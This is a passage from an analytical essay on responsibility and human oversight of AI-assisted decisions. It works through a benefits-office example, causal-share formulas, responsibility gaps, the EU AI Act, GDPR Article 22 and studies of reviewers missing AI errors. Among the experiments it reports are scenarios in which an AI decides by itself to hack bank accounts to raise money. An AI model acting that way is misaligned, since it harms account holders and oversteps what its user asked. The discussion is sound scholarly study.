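Douer and Meyer measure both distances from the combined estimate, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If we apply the numbers from their main example to the officer, the "overpaid" mark alone implies a 72% chance that the claimant was overpaid, the evidence in the file alone implies 1%, and everything together implies 8%. The combined estimate is then 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the officer's, so the officer supplied about 79% of the information.

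The second measure is how reasonable the decision was. Suppose a correct decision earns 10 points, wrongly stopping a payment loses 10, and missing an overpayment loses 20. With an 8% chance of overpayment, stopping the payment has an expected value of −8.4 points, and continuing it has an expected value of 7.6. Continuing is the better option, so it receives the maximum score of 1. It keeps that score even if the claimant later turns out to have been overpaid.

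A worse option's score is e raised to the power of minus its disadvantage in points. Stopping the payment is 16 points worse, so it scores almost zero. But if the office counted the same gains and losses in tens of points, the disadvantage would be 1.6 and the score would be 0.20. The decision is the same, so intermediate scores mean little unless there is a good reason to choose one unit over another. The ranking of the options is more reliable, although it still depends on whose values the points reflect. If the office penalises officers only for missed overpayments, stopping doubtful payments may look reasonable to the officer and terrible to claimants.

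The single-decision measure handles agreement better than the average share does. Suppose half of the claimants in such files have been overpaid, and the mark and the officer's own reading each imply an 80% chance of overpayment. If the two sources are independent, together they imply 94%. The combined estimate is equally far from the two 80% estimates, so the officer gets a 50% share despite agreeing with the classifier.

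The calculation needs probabilities that an investigator will rarely have. Someone would have to estimate how much more often a suspicious bank transfer occurs among overpaid claimants than among others. The calculation also assumes that the officer noticed the transfer and gave it the right weight, which may be what the inquiry has to find out.

### Why a low share does not settle blame

The average share counts any unpredictability in a person's decisions as a contribution. An officer who ignores the files and decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. To a lesser degree, this also happened with the weaker students who had the accurate system, because part of their large share consisted of mistakes that the system would not have made. An office that set its staff a target share could make its decisions worse.

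Conversely, a careful officer can have a share of zero. Suppose the officer reads every file thoroughly, reaches a conclusion before looking at the mark, and agrees with the mark every time because the classifier happens to be right. Anyone could predict these decisions from the marks, even though the marks did not influence them. Douer and Meyer note that their measure equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association. An association between marks and decisions does not show that the marks caused the decisions.

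*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead measures the value of an AI system's information by how much it adds to what the person already knows. By that standard, the classifier contributed nothing to the careful officer's decisions. The officer and the classifier each made the other redundant, but Douer and Meyer's formula counts all the information they had in common as the classifier's contribution.

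The formula also does not include the power to refuse. Two officers who sign every marked file both have a share of zero, even if one could have stopped any decision and the other's "reject" button was broken. Observers seem to care about this power, or something close to it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did so. Participants judged the person more of a cause and more blameworthy than the AI. In another version, the AI only told the person to make money, and the person chose the hacking. Ratings of blame then averaged 94 for the person and 25 for the AI. If people always obeyed such instructions, the formula would give the person in the first version a share of zero, even though they could have refused.

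These gaps explain why a low share is not an excuse. Accountability depends on control, knowledge and duty, and the formula measures none of them directly. The factory operator might deserve to be excused because following the alert was sensible, not because their share was zero. An operator who obeyed a notoriously faulty sensor every time would also have a share of zero, but a much weaker excuse. A high share doesn't establish blame either, since an officer who rightly overturns many bad marks will also have a high share.

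A test with mock files could separate a careful officer from one who rubber-stamps. Suppose two officers each have a share of 8% on real files, and a researcher mixes in 20 mock files with marks that are clearly wrong. One officer overturns 18 of those marks and the other overturns 2. The first officer was refusing marks only when there was a reason to, while the second was probably not checking. The officers should not be able to tell which files are mock, or the second may start checking just for the test.

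### Other measures, and an objection to percentages

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) studies road users and robots that share a space. Its metric of causal responsibility, as its name suggests, concerns how far one party's behaviour reduces the actions available to another. The metric originally applied to discrete moves on a grid, and this paper extends it to continuous movement. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups.

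A car that swerves into a cyclist's path may leave the cyclist with only one safe move, even if the swerve was predictable. Considering the available options in the same way at the benefits office would distinguish an officer with a working "reject" button from one without it, which Douer and Meyer's formula can't do. This would be difficult, though, because officers can almost always refuse in principle, but a lack of time or fear of a reprimand usually limits them. Someone would have to decide how much pressure makes an option unavailable.

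*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses mathematical research done with AI, questions whether anyone should give percentages at all. It argues that a split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures. A split based on time spent, for example, could be very different from one based on amount of text. This objection doesn't apply to Douer and Meyer's formula, which specifically measures unpredictability. The formula is less suited to the paper's other point, that contributions can depend on each other. A mathematician may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the mathematician then needs to finish the proof. Similarly, an officer might ask an AI assistant to look for undeclared income, read what it finds, and decide on that basis. The decision may be predictable from the assistant's answer, even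 though the assistant gave that answer only because the officer asked.

The paper recommends describing what the people and the AI each did. For the officer's file, an investigator might write that the classifier marked it as overpaid, that the officer had the bank records open for four minutes, and that the officer had the authority to reject the mark. The investigator could also report the officer's share of past decisions, along with the number of files used to calculate it.

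## Deciding who is accountable

Whether the officer must answer for the stopped payment or deserves blame for it depends on how far the officer met the conditions of moral accountability. An investigator may know that the officer had the bank records open for four minutes and had the authority to reject the mark, but those facts alone are not enough to decide either question.

### Control, knowledge and role

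*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) combines the usual conditions of control and knowledge, holding people responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. When many people could have prevented an outcome, their roles help determine who must answer for it. A cleaner who passes an unlocked screen could open the claimant's file, but nobody can reasonably ask the cleaner why the payment stopped, because reviewing the file is the officer's job.

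The knowledge condition covers what people should have found out as well as what they knew. Otherwise, anyone could escape blame by not finding out. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager can't foresee any particular crash, but still deserves blame because they "could and should have known better".

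These conditions matter more for blame than for answerability. Officers must explain any decision that was theirs to make, but they deserve blame only if they also had enough control and knowledge to do better. Legal liability depends on the law. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

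Officials also have a duty of public accountability, which private citizens lack. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining it as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The officer owes the claimant an explanation because the decision harmed the claimant. As a civil servant, the officer also owes an explanation to an appeal tribunal.

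### Three officers and one letter

Suppose the classifier marks a file as overpaid because a deposit looks like wages. The claimant's employer explains in a letter that the deposit was a refund of travel costs, so the claimant is entitled to the full payment. Suppose also that three officers at different offices, Maya, Sam and Joel, each sign this file.

| | Maya | Sam | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 30 minutes | 40 seconds | 30 minutes |
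| Employer's letter | In the file | Missing, because the office never scanned it | In the file |
| Power to reject the mark | Yes | Only by citing evidence from the file | Yes |
| What the officer did | Read the letter and signed | Glanced at the summary and signed | Signed without opening the file |
| Must the officer answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the officer deserve blame? | Depends on her reasons | No | Yes |

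Maya had both control and knowledge, so whether she is to blame depends on why she signed. If the letter was so badly worded that a careful colleague might have misread it, she made an honest mistake. If it was clear and she signed because rejecting a mark involves more paperwork, she deserves blame.

If the claimant asks Sam why he signed, Sam has a good answer. He had 40 seconds, he couldn't have known about the letter, and without it he had no evidence to cite. An investigator should still ask whether he could have done something earlier. If he had a safe way to report the time limit but said nothing for a year, he may deserve some blame. That is less serious than knowingly stopping a payment the claimant was entitled to, and the managers who set the limit bear more responsibility than he does.

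Joel didn't know about the letter either, but he could have read it in two minutes. His ignorance came from not doing his job, so it doesn't excuse him. The case would be harder if the letter had been missing from his file as well. He would still have neglected his duty, but opening the file wouldn't have saved the claimant's money. Philosophers disagree about how much that kind of luck should affect blame.

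### Feelings as excuses and as evidence

After the appeal, the investigator asks Sam and Joel to rate their control over the outcome and their guilt from 0 to 100. Both rate their control at 10, but Joel rates his guilt at 0 and Sam rates his at 95.

Joel's answers may be sincere. People who sign without reading have formed no view of their own about the claimant, so they may well experience the result as the computer's doing. But if that experience excused him, his own neglect would have given him the excuse, and the least attentive officers would have the strongest excuses. Not feeling guilty doesn't excuse him either, because feeling guilty partly depends on judging that one has done wrong, and Joel may have misjudged his conduct or never considered it.

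Sam's judgment of himself can be just as mistaken. An investigator shouldn't ignore strong guilt, because it sometimes comes from knowing something that others don't. It makes sense to ask Sam what he thinks he should have done. If he says he should have known about the letter, the investigator can check the office's records, which show that he couldn't have. Whether it is still good for him to feel guilty is a separate question.

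One could object that a badly reduced sense of control does sometimes lessen blame. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who acts on a craving without endorsing it. Philosophers often treat this as a possible excuse because the action isn't fully the addict's own. Schiller and colleagues ask whether people can fully own plans that an AI assistant made for them. An officer who approves hundreds of marks a day, and feels as if they are only watching their own hand move, might claim a similar excuse.

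The objection is right about severe cases, but people in those cases are excused mainly because they have lost the capacity to control what they do. The addict may be unable to resist the craving, and someone having a seizure can't stop their hand from moving, however it feels. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list the psychological capacity to respond appropriately as one requirement of meaningful control. An investigator can look for that capacity by asking what would have made the officer stop. If Joel would have opened the file on seeing his neighbour's name, he was able to open it. An officer at the end of a fourteen-hour shift might have signed anything, in which case much of the blame belongs to whoever set the shift.

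A false belief about control can also excuse someone. If the software displays "payment stopped" before the officer has signed, the officer may reasonably conclude that rejecting the mark is pointless. The officer can still prevent the loss but doesn't know it, and the fault is in the display.

In cases between these and Joel's, a weak sense of control might make it harder for people to use the control they have. If so, it seems fair to blame them somewhat less. The effects in experiments are usually too small to matter in this way. For example, control ratings fell modestly with the virtual partner Bobby, but that is no reason to think that anyone became unable to read a file.

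### The dispute over responsibility gaps

If Sam isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias argues that AI will make such cases common. Operators of an ordinary machine know from the manual what it will do, so they accept responsibility for using it. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

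He argues that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory put everyone in the technician's position. A lift that adapts to the traffic in a building might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings during use. A lift that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so even a better programmer couldn't have prevented them. Since neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control, blaming either would be unjust. And since society won't give up such machines, it faces a responsibility gap.

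Matthias considers having a human expert verify every output of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He dismisses the idea because the machine is meant for places without an expert, and nobody would need it if experts could check everything. Benefits offices do use people to check, but Matthias also says that supervision is impossible when a machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast. That applies to benefits offices too, so Sam's presence does little to close the gap.

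The weakest step in the argument is the inference from unpredictable errors to a lack of responsibility. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But suppose 3% of an office's 10,000 "overpaid" marks are wrong. Nobody can predict which claimants will suffer, but a manager who knows the error rate can predict that about 300 will. The manager could give officers more time, or keep payments going until claimants have replied. A manager who does nothing has enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. The argument also assumes that the machine learns during use, but a benefits classifier may not change after training.

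Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this view "fatalism" and argue that it covers only one of four gaps. The examples from the benefits office are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The supplier, the ministry and the manager each made a small, excusable mistake |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | The officer can't tell the claimant why the file received a mark |
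| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | The supplier keeps the classifier's workings secret from the tribunal |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | The developers care about overall accuracy and never ask what a wrong mark does to a claimant |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A no-fault compensation scheme would repay the claimant without explaining anything. Software that explains its marks would help Maya answer the claimant, but Sam could make little use of it in 40 seconds.

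Public accountability is a particular problem in welfare offices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how software moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts who rarely meet the public and often work for private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in the systems some US states used to allocate benefits.

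Other philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Kiener (2025) thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that no one is to blame for some harms, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is a gap in control, which exists when a machine falls short of the control needed to keep its risks morally acceptable.

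Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that society accepts some harms as blameless, as when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They reply that nobody has yet agreed what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that letting engineers decide would let them set the standard for their own blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, because machines can relieve them of choices in which every option is wrong in some way. That argument doesn't apply to the decision on the claimant's file, which had a right answer.

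Part of the dispute is about words. If everyone took proper care and the payment still stopped, there was harm but nobody deserves blame, so there is no gap to fill. If Sam's manager knew about the error rate, the manager is to blame. The difficult case is the first row of the table. Suppose the supplier tested the classifier on old data, the ministry chose a sensitive setting because it expected officers to catch the errors, and the manager cut the time per file because the ministry had approved the system. Each had some reason to rely on the others, yet together they wronged hundreds of people. It seems that someone should be accountable, but several small, partly excused failings may not add up to as much blame as the harm seems to warrant. A real gap in blame is therefore possible, though probably rarer than Matthias suggests.

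A gap in answerability is easier to close. The office can assign a named person to find out what happened and explain it to the claimant, whether or not that person deserves any blame.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough to provide it. The person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They may influence one part of a process but not more important parts, or they may not understand what the system can do. All of this could be true of Sam, even though he is in the loop.

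They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system, which includes the people as well as the software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. At the benefits office, the main reason is presumably to pay claimants what they are entitled to. An auditor could test for tracking by altering copies of a file. The decision should change when the employer's letter is added, but not when the claimant's surname is changed. Maya's office can pass this test even if the classifier ignores letters, as long as she reads and acts on them. Joel's office uses the same software but fails the test.

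The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one suitable person in the chain of design and use. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that person must understand what the system can and can't do, be aware that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour, and be capable of fulfilling that role. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the classifier often mistakes refunds for wages, but they regard errors as the officers' concern. Sam accepts that he must answer for errors, but nobody has told him about the refunds. The system fails the condition because no single person has both the knowledge and the moral awareness.

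Neither condition requires someone to approve every decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car on a dedicated lane with readable signs could be under meaningful human control without supervision. Adding human input doesn't guarantee control. An officer who overturned marks at random would have a large causal share in the decisions but would make them track the claimants' entitlements less well.

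The account is less clear about whose reasons are relevant. The ministry may mainly want to recover money, while claimants don't want the office to stop any payments by mistake. Software that followed the ministry's wishes perfectly could still treat claimants badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping everyone involved and their reasons, which would expose the conflict but not resolve it.

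### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails the tracing condition, the nearest operator may become a "moral crumple zone", a term Madeleine Clare Elish introduced. She explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Many people blamed operator error, although the control panel had not shown the operators that the valve was still open.

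Sam would be in the same position if the office disciplined him for missing a letter that it had never scanned. Joel's case shows that someone in a crumple zone can be at fault. He deserves blame for not opening the file, but if his managers knew that most officers skipped files and dismissed only him, he would also be taking their share of the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope that the tracing condition will prevent both scapegoating, in which people blame only the driver for an avoidable crash, and impunity, in which they blame nobody.

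### Whom observers blame

Experiments on how people attribute responsibility can help predict where crumple zones will form. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, analysed responses from 746 people who each read one story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

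When the driver crashed, having the assistant on lowered the driver's average rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, which still left the driver's 68 points above the assistant's. When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, which left the two roughly equal. The assistant therefore received much more credit for success than responsibility for failure. Participants largely saw the assistant as a tool, and whether it spoke or vibrated made no detectable difference.

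A follow-up with 194 people used the same crash story with a warning device that had no AI. Participants did not rate the device as more responsible when it was on. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and a device only if the device has AI. The evidence for this is good for the device but weaker for the driver, whose average rating still fell by 17 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 29). The team reports no effect on the driver's rating because its statistical model, a type designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave a wider margin of error. A fall of 17 points is not clearly different from one of 28, so any warning device might make a driver seem less responsible.

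An accurate warning gives a driver more knowledge, so a driver who crashes despite one should usually have less of an excuse. Unless participants assumed that the assistant had given bad advice, they were wrong to rate the driver as less responsible.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* also includes experiments in which an AI does the hacking. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three stories about an AI that stole money from bank accounts, and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

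| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money quickly, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The user talked about funding a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself to get money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

The user who only talked about a campaign received about as much blame as the one who gave the AI an open-ended order to make money, even though the first user did nothing obviously wrong.

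Participants also blamed humans more than AI systems for the same act. A human who ordered the hacking received an average blame rating of 87, but an AI that gave the same order to a human received 57. For carrying out the order, the averages were 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Blaming the human more is reasonable if Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can't be morally responsible.

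The way a story describes the technology also affects how much people blame the user. In a later experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money received an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, even though the user behaved the same way in both stories. The difference is large, but the two groups took part in separate experiments. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered this user's blame ratings, even though in the new story the user had left the AI unsupervised.

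The paper claims that its results run counter to the responsibility gap because participants still held humans responsible, but this doesn't follow. Matthias argued that nobody would meet the conditions for just blame, and warned against the injustice of blaming people for machines they couldn't control. If people assign blame anyway, that may be the injustice he feared. The paper itself calls its approach descriptive rather than normative.

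A survey can show that most people resent Sam, but not whether they are right to. A defender could reply that responsibility is a social practice, so what people think partly determines who is responsible. The philosopher P.F. Strawson connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. But as Matthias puts the idea, a responsible person is "rightly" subject to these attitudes. The people who resent Sam may not know about the 40 seconds or the missing letter. If they did know and still resented him, they would need to give him a reason.

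Findings about attribution are still useful for designing an inquiry. A panel reviewing stopped payments could first establish how much time, evidence and authority the officer had, and only then hear how the claimant suffered or whether the software counts as AI. Otherwise it might easily treat Sam and Joel alike, since both signed within seconds and stopped a payment that should have continued.

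## What human-in-the-loop rules depend on

A government might require an officer to sign every stopped payment for at least three reasons. The officer might catch some of the classifier's mistakes. The signature might guarantee that somebody has to answer to the claimant. Or the government might think it disrespectful to take away someone's income before a person has considered their case. A rule can serve one of these purposes and fail to serve the others. For example, an officer who catches no mistakes can still explain the decision, while a second classifier might catch more mistakes than the officer but couldn't give the claimant a hearing.

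*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines what must be true of the human for this kind of safeguard to work. One way to find out is to imagine an officer who lacks a sense of agency, felt responsibility or accountability, with everything else unchanged, and consider whether the rule would still work. The test should also cover real power to intervene, which the officer has if they can recognise a wrong mark and have the time and authority to reject it.

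### The removal test

The rule can catch errors even if the officer has no sense of agency. The officer may feel that the computer is running things but still read each file, notice refunds that the classifier has mistaken for wages, and reject those marks, so the claimants keep their money. An officer who doesn't feel responsible can also catch errors, provided that something else, such as professional pride, makes them check.

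If nobody may question officers about their decisions, a conscientious officer keeps checking, but one who checked only because of the appeal tribunal stops. That second officer checked because they expected to be questioned, which is different from being accountable. An officer who wrongly believes that a tribunal might call them will check just as carefully as one who is right. But if they have no real power to intervene, the errors go through whatever the officers feel or expect.

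If the rule's purpose is to make someone answerable, the officer's experience hardly matters. The claimant can rightly ask for reasons even if the officer felt no control and feels no responsibility, although the answer may be grudging. Removing accountability defeats this purpose by definition. Removing the officer's power usually defeats it too, because the officer can only say that the decision wasn't theirs to change. The office would then need to put forward someone who could have changed it.

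Respect is harder to test because people disagree about what it requires. On a modest view, claimants should be able to put their case to someone who can understand it and act on it. That person doesn't need a sense of agency to do this. But an officer who listens politely and regards the outcome as none of their concern gives the claimant less than they might want. Claimants also lose something if they can plead with the officer but can't demand reasons. If the officer can't change the decision, the hearing is a pretence, and arguably more insulting than an openly computer-generated letter.

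| Purpose of the rule | No sense of agency | No felt responsibility | No accountability | No real power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Works | Works if the officer has another reason to check | Works if the officer cares or expects questions | Fails |
| Ensuring that someone must answer | Works | Works | Fails | Fails, unless someone with the power answers instead |
| Showing respect | Works | Works less well | Works less well | Fails |

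None of the purposes directly requires a sense of agency. It could matter indirectly, if people who feel less in control also check less carefully. The removal test can't rule this out, because it holds the officer's behaviour fixed. But an employer who finds that control ratings have fallen would need separate evidence that checking has worsened before concluding that the rule has failed.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a reviewer

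The EU AI Act treats systems that help public authorities decide on benefits as high-risk. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight should aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", which mostly means catching errors. Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the system's capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. This wording presupposes that overseers have knowledge and power, but not that they experience control in any particular way or feel responsible.

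The Article's most psychological requirement is that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. This assumes that awareness of the bias helps people resist it, which is doubtful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Article 14 requires the provider only to make oversight possible. Joel, the officer who signed without opening the file, had the same software as Maya, who read hers, so if the software complies in Maya's office, it also complies in Joel's.

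Article 26 requires the employers and agencies that use the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That wording comes close to real power to intervene but doesn't mention time. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on medical AI, lists time to assess the outputs as one of four conditions for meaningful oversight, alongside knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and practical ability to intervene. Sam, who had 40 seconds per file, could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read. His manager could reply that Article 26 also preserves an employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

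Article 26 requires the organisation to keep the system's logs for at least six months and to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. These duties make it easier to answer to the claimant, but neither article makes the overseer do so personally.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 adds that two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because two reviewers who each miss 40% of false matches will both miss only 16% if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if the second just trusts the first. Experiments on shared decisions give some reason to worry that this will happen, since people report less control and less responsibility when somebody else could have acted or had a say.

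These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several of them. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include the benefits classifier, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page gives 2 August 2028.

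### A signature may not take a decision out of Article 22

An older rule already in force, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, people keep at least the right to "obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

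Those rights are a matter of respect as well as accuracy, because they give the person affected a hearing. They depend on someone who can listen and change the result. The protection is vaguer when a law authorises the automated decision, as one might for benefits. Article 22 then requires only "suitable measures" to protect people, though the regulation's preamble says these should include human intervention "in any case".

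*Case C‑634/21* (2023) made it riskier for a benefits office to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign decisions so that they don't count as solely automated. This judgment by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the details, claiming trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that a lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have the details. Each organisation could therefore refer the applicant to the other.

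The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the uncertain element was whether there was a "decision", and that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders used the scores.

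The ruling assumes very little about the loan officer's state of mind. An officer might read every application thoughtfully and feel fully responsible, but if low scores still lead to refusal almost every time, the score may count as the decision. The test depends on a pattern across many applications, so it is closer to the causal share than to anything a questionnaire could measure.

The same reasoning may not apply to the benefits office. SCHUFA involved an applicant, a lender and a credit agency, and the Court was worried that the applicant could get an explanation from neither the lender nor the agency. The cases are similar if an outside supplier produces the marks and keeps the method secret. If the office runs its own classifier, the claimant at least knows whom to ask, and the dispute would probably be over whether the officer's review was substantial enough that the decision was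 not solely automated. In either case, the office should expect to be asked how often an "overpaid" mark leads to a stopped payment.

### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US policy on autonomous weapons is less specific. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the department's announcement of the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

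"Judgment" presupposes a person who weighs reasons, so reflexively pressing a button wouldn't qualify. But the directive doesn't require this person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment hours earlier by choosing the area, time and kind of target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" with no fixed level for all circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers very different weapons, but it also makes violations difficult to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities that dated from the 2012 version.

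In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill under which commanders and operators would "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In Hart's terms, "responsibility" here could mean the duties of a role or liability for what goes wrong. If it means only liability, a commander could satisfy the requirement without any practical way to stop an attack. The draft also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which suggests that the committee meant more than liability.

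### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they shared two problems. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

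Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses to introduce the problem. Participants received pretrial case files with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The participants weren't judges, but a reviewer who can't tell when to trust the score will have trouble correcting it.

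Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested people with medical training on a system that was failing. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited the advice so that it was correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0% of each following ten. For the last ten, the moving image of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

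Half of the participants saw the advice first. The other half classified each sound and rated their confidence before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer. Having people answer first is a common remedy for over-reliance, because it gives them a view of their own to compare with the advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have achieved 50%. There were only two possible answers and all of the AI's advice in the last block was wrong, so participants were correct in that block exactly when they disagreed with it. Only six people mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

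Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, participants who decided first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but a simple comparison of these two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it is too early to conclude that deciding first does harm. Among those who decided first, initial decisions were about as accurate in the later blocks as in the earlier ones, but confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

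These participants had more power than most reviewers, since they gave the final answer and could replay each recording as often as they liked. They still abandoned correct answers, so time and authority aren't enough unless reviewers can also recognise when the system is wrong. However, the experiment was artificial, because the decline was unusually steep and always came in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. The published analysis also didn't cover felt responsibility, so it can't show whether people who felt more responsible caught more errors.

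*Augmentation or erosion?* also finds that evidence of harm from reliance on AI is limited, while AI assistance has increased detection in mammography screening and colonoscopy. But a human-in-the-loop rule requires clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, and increased detection doesn't show that they do.

### Making people answer for accuracy

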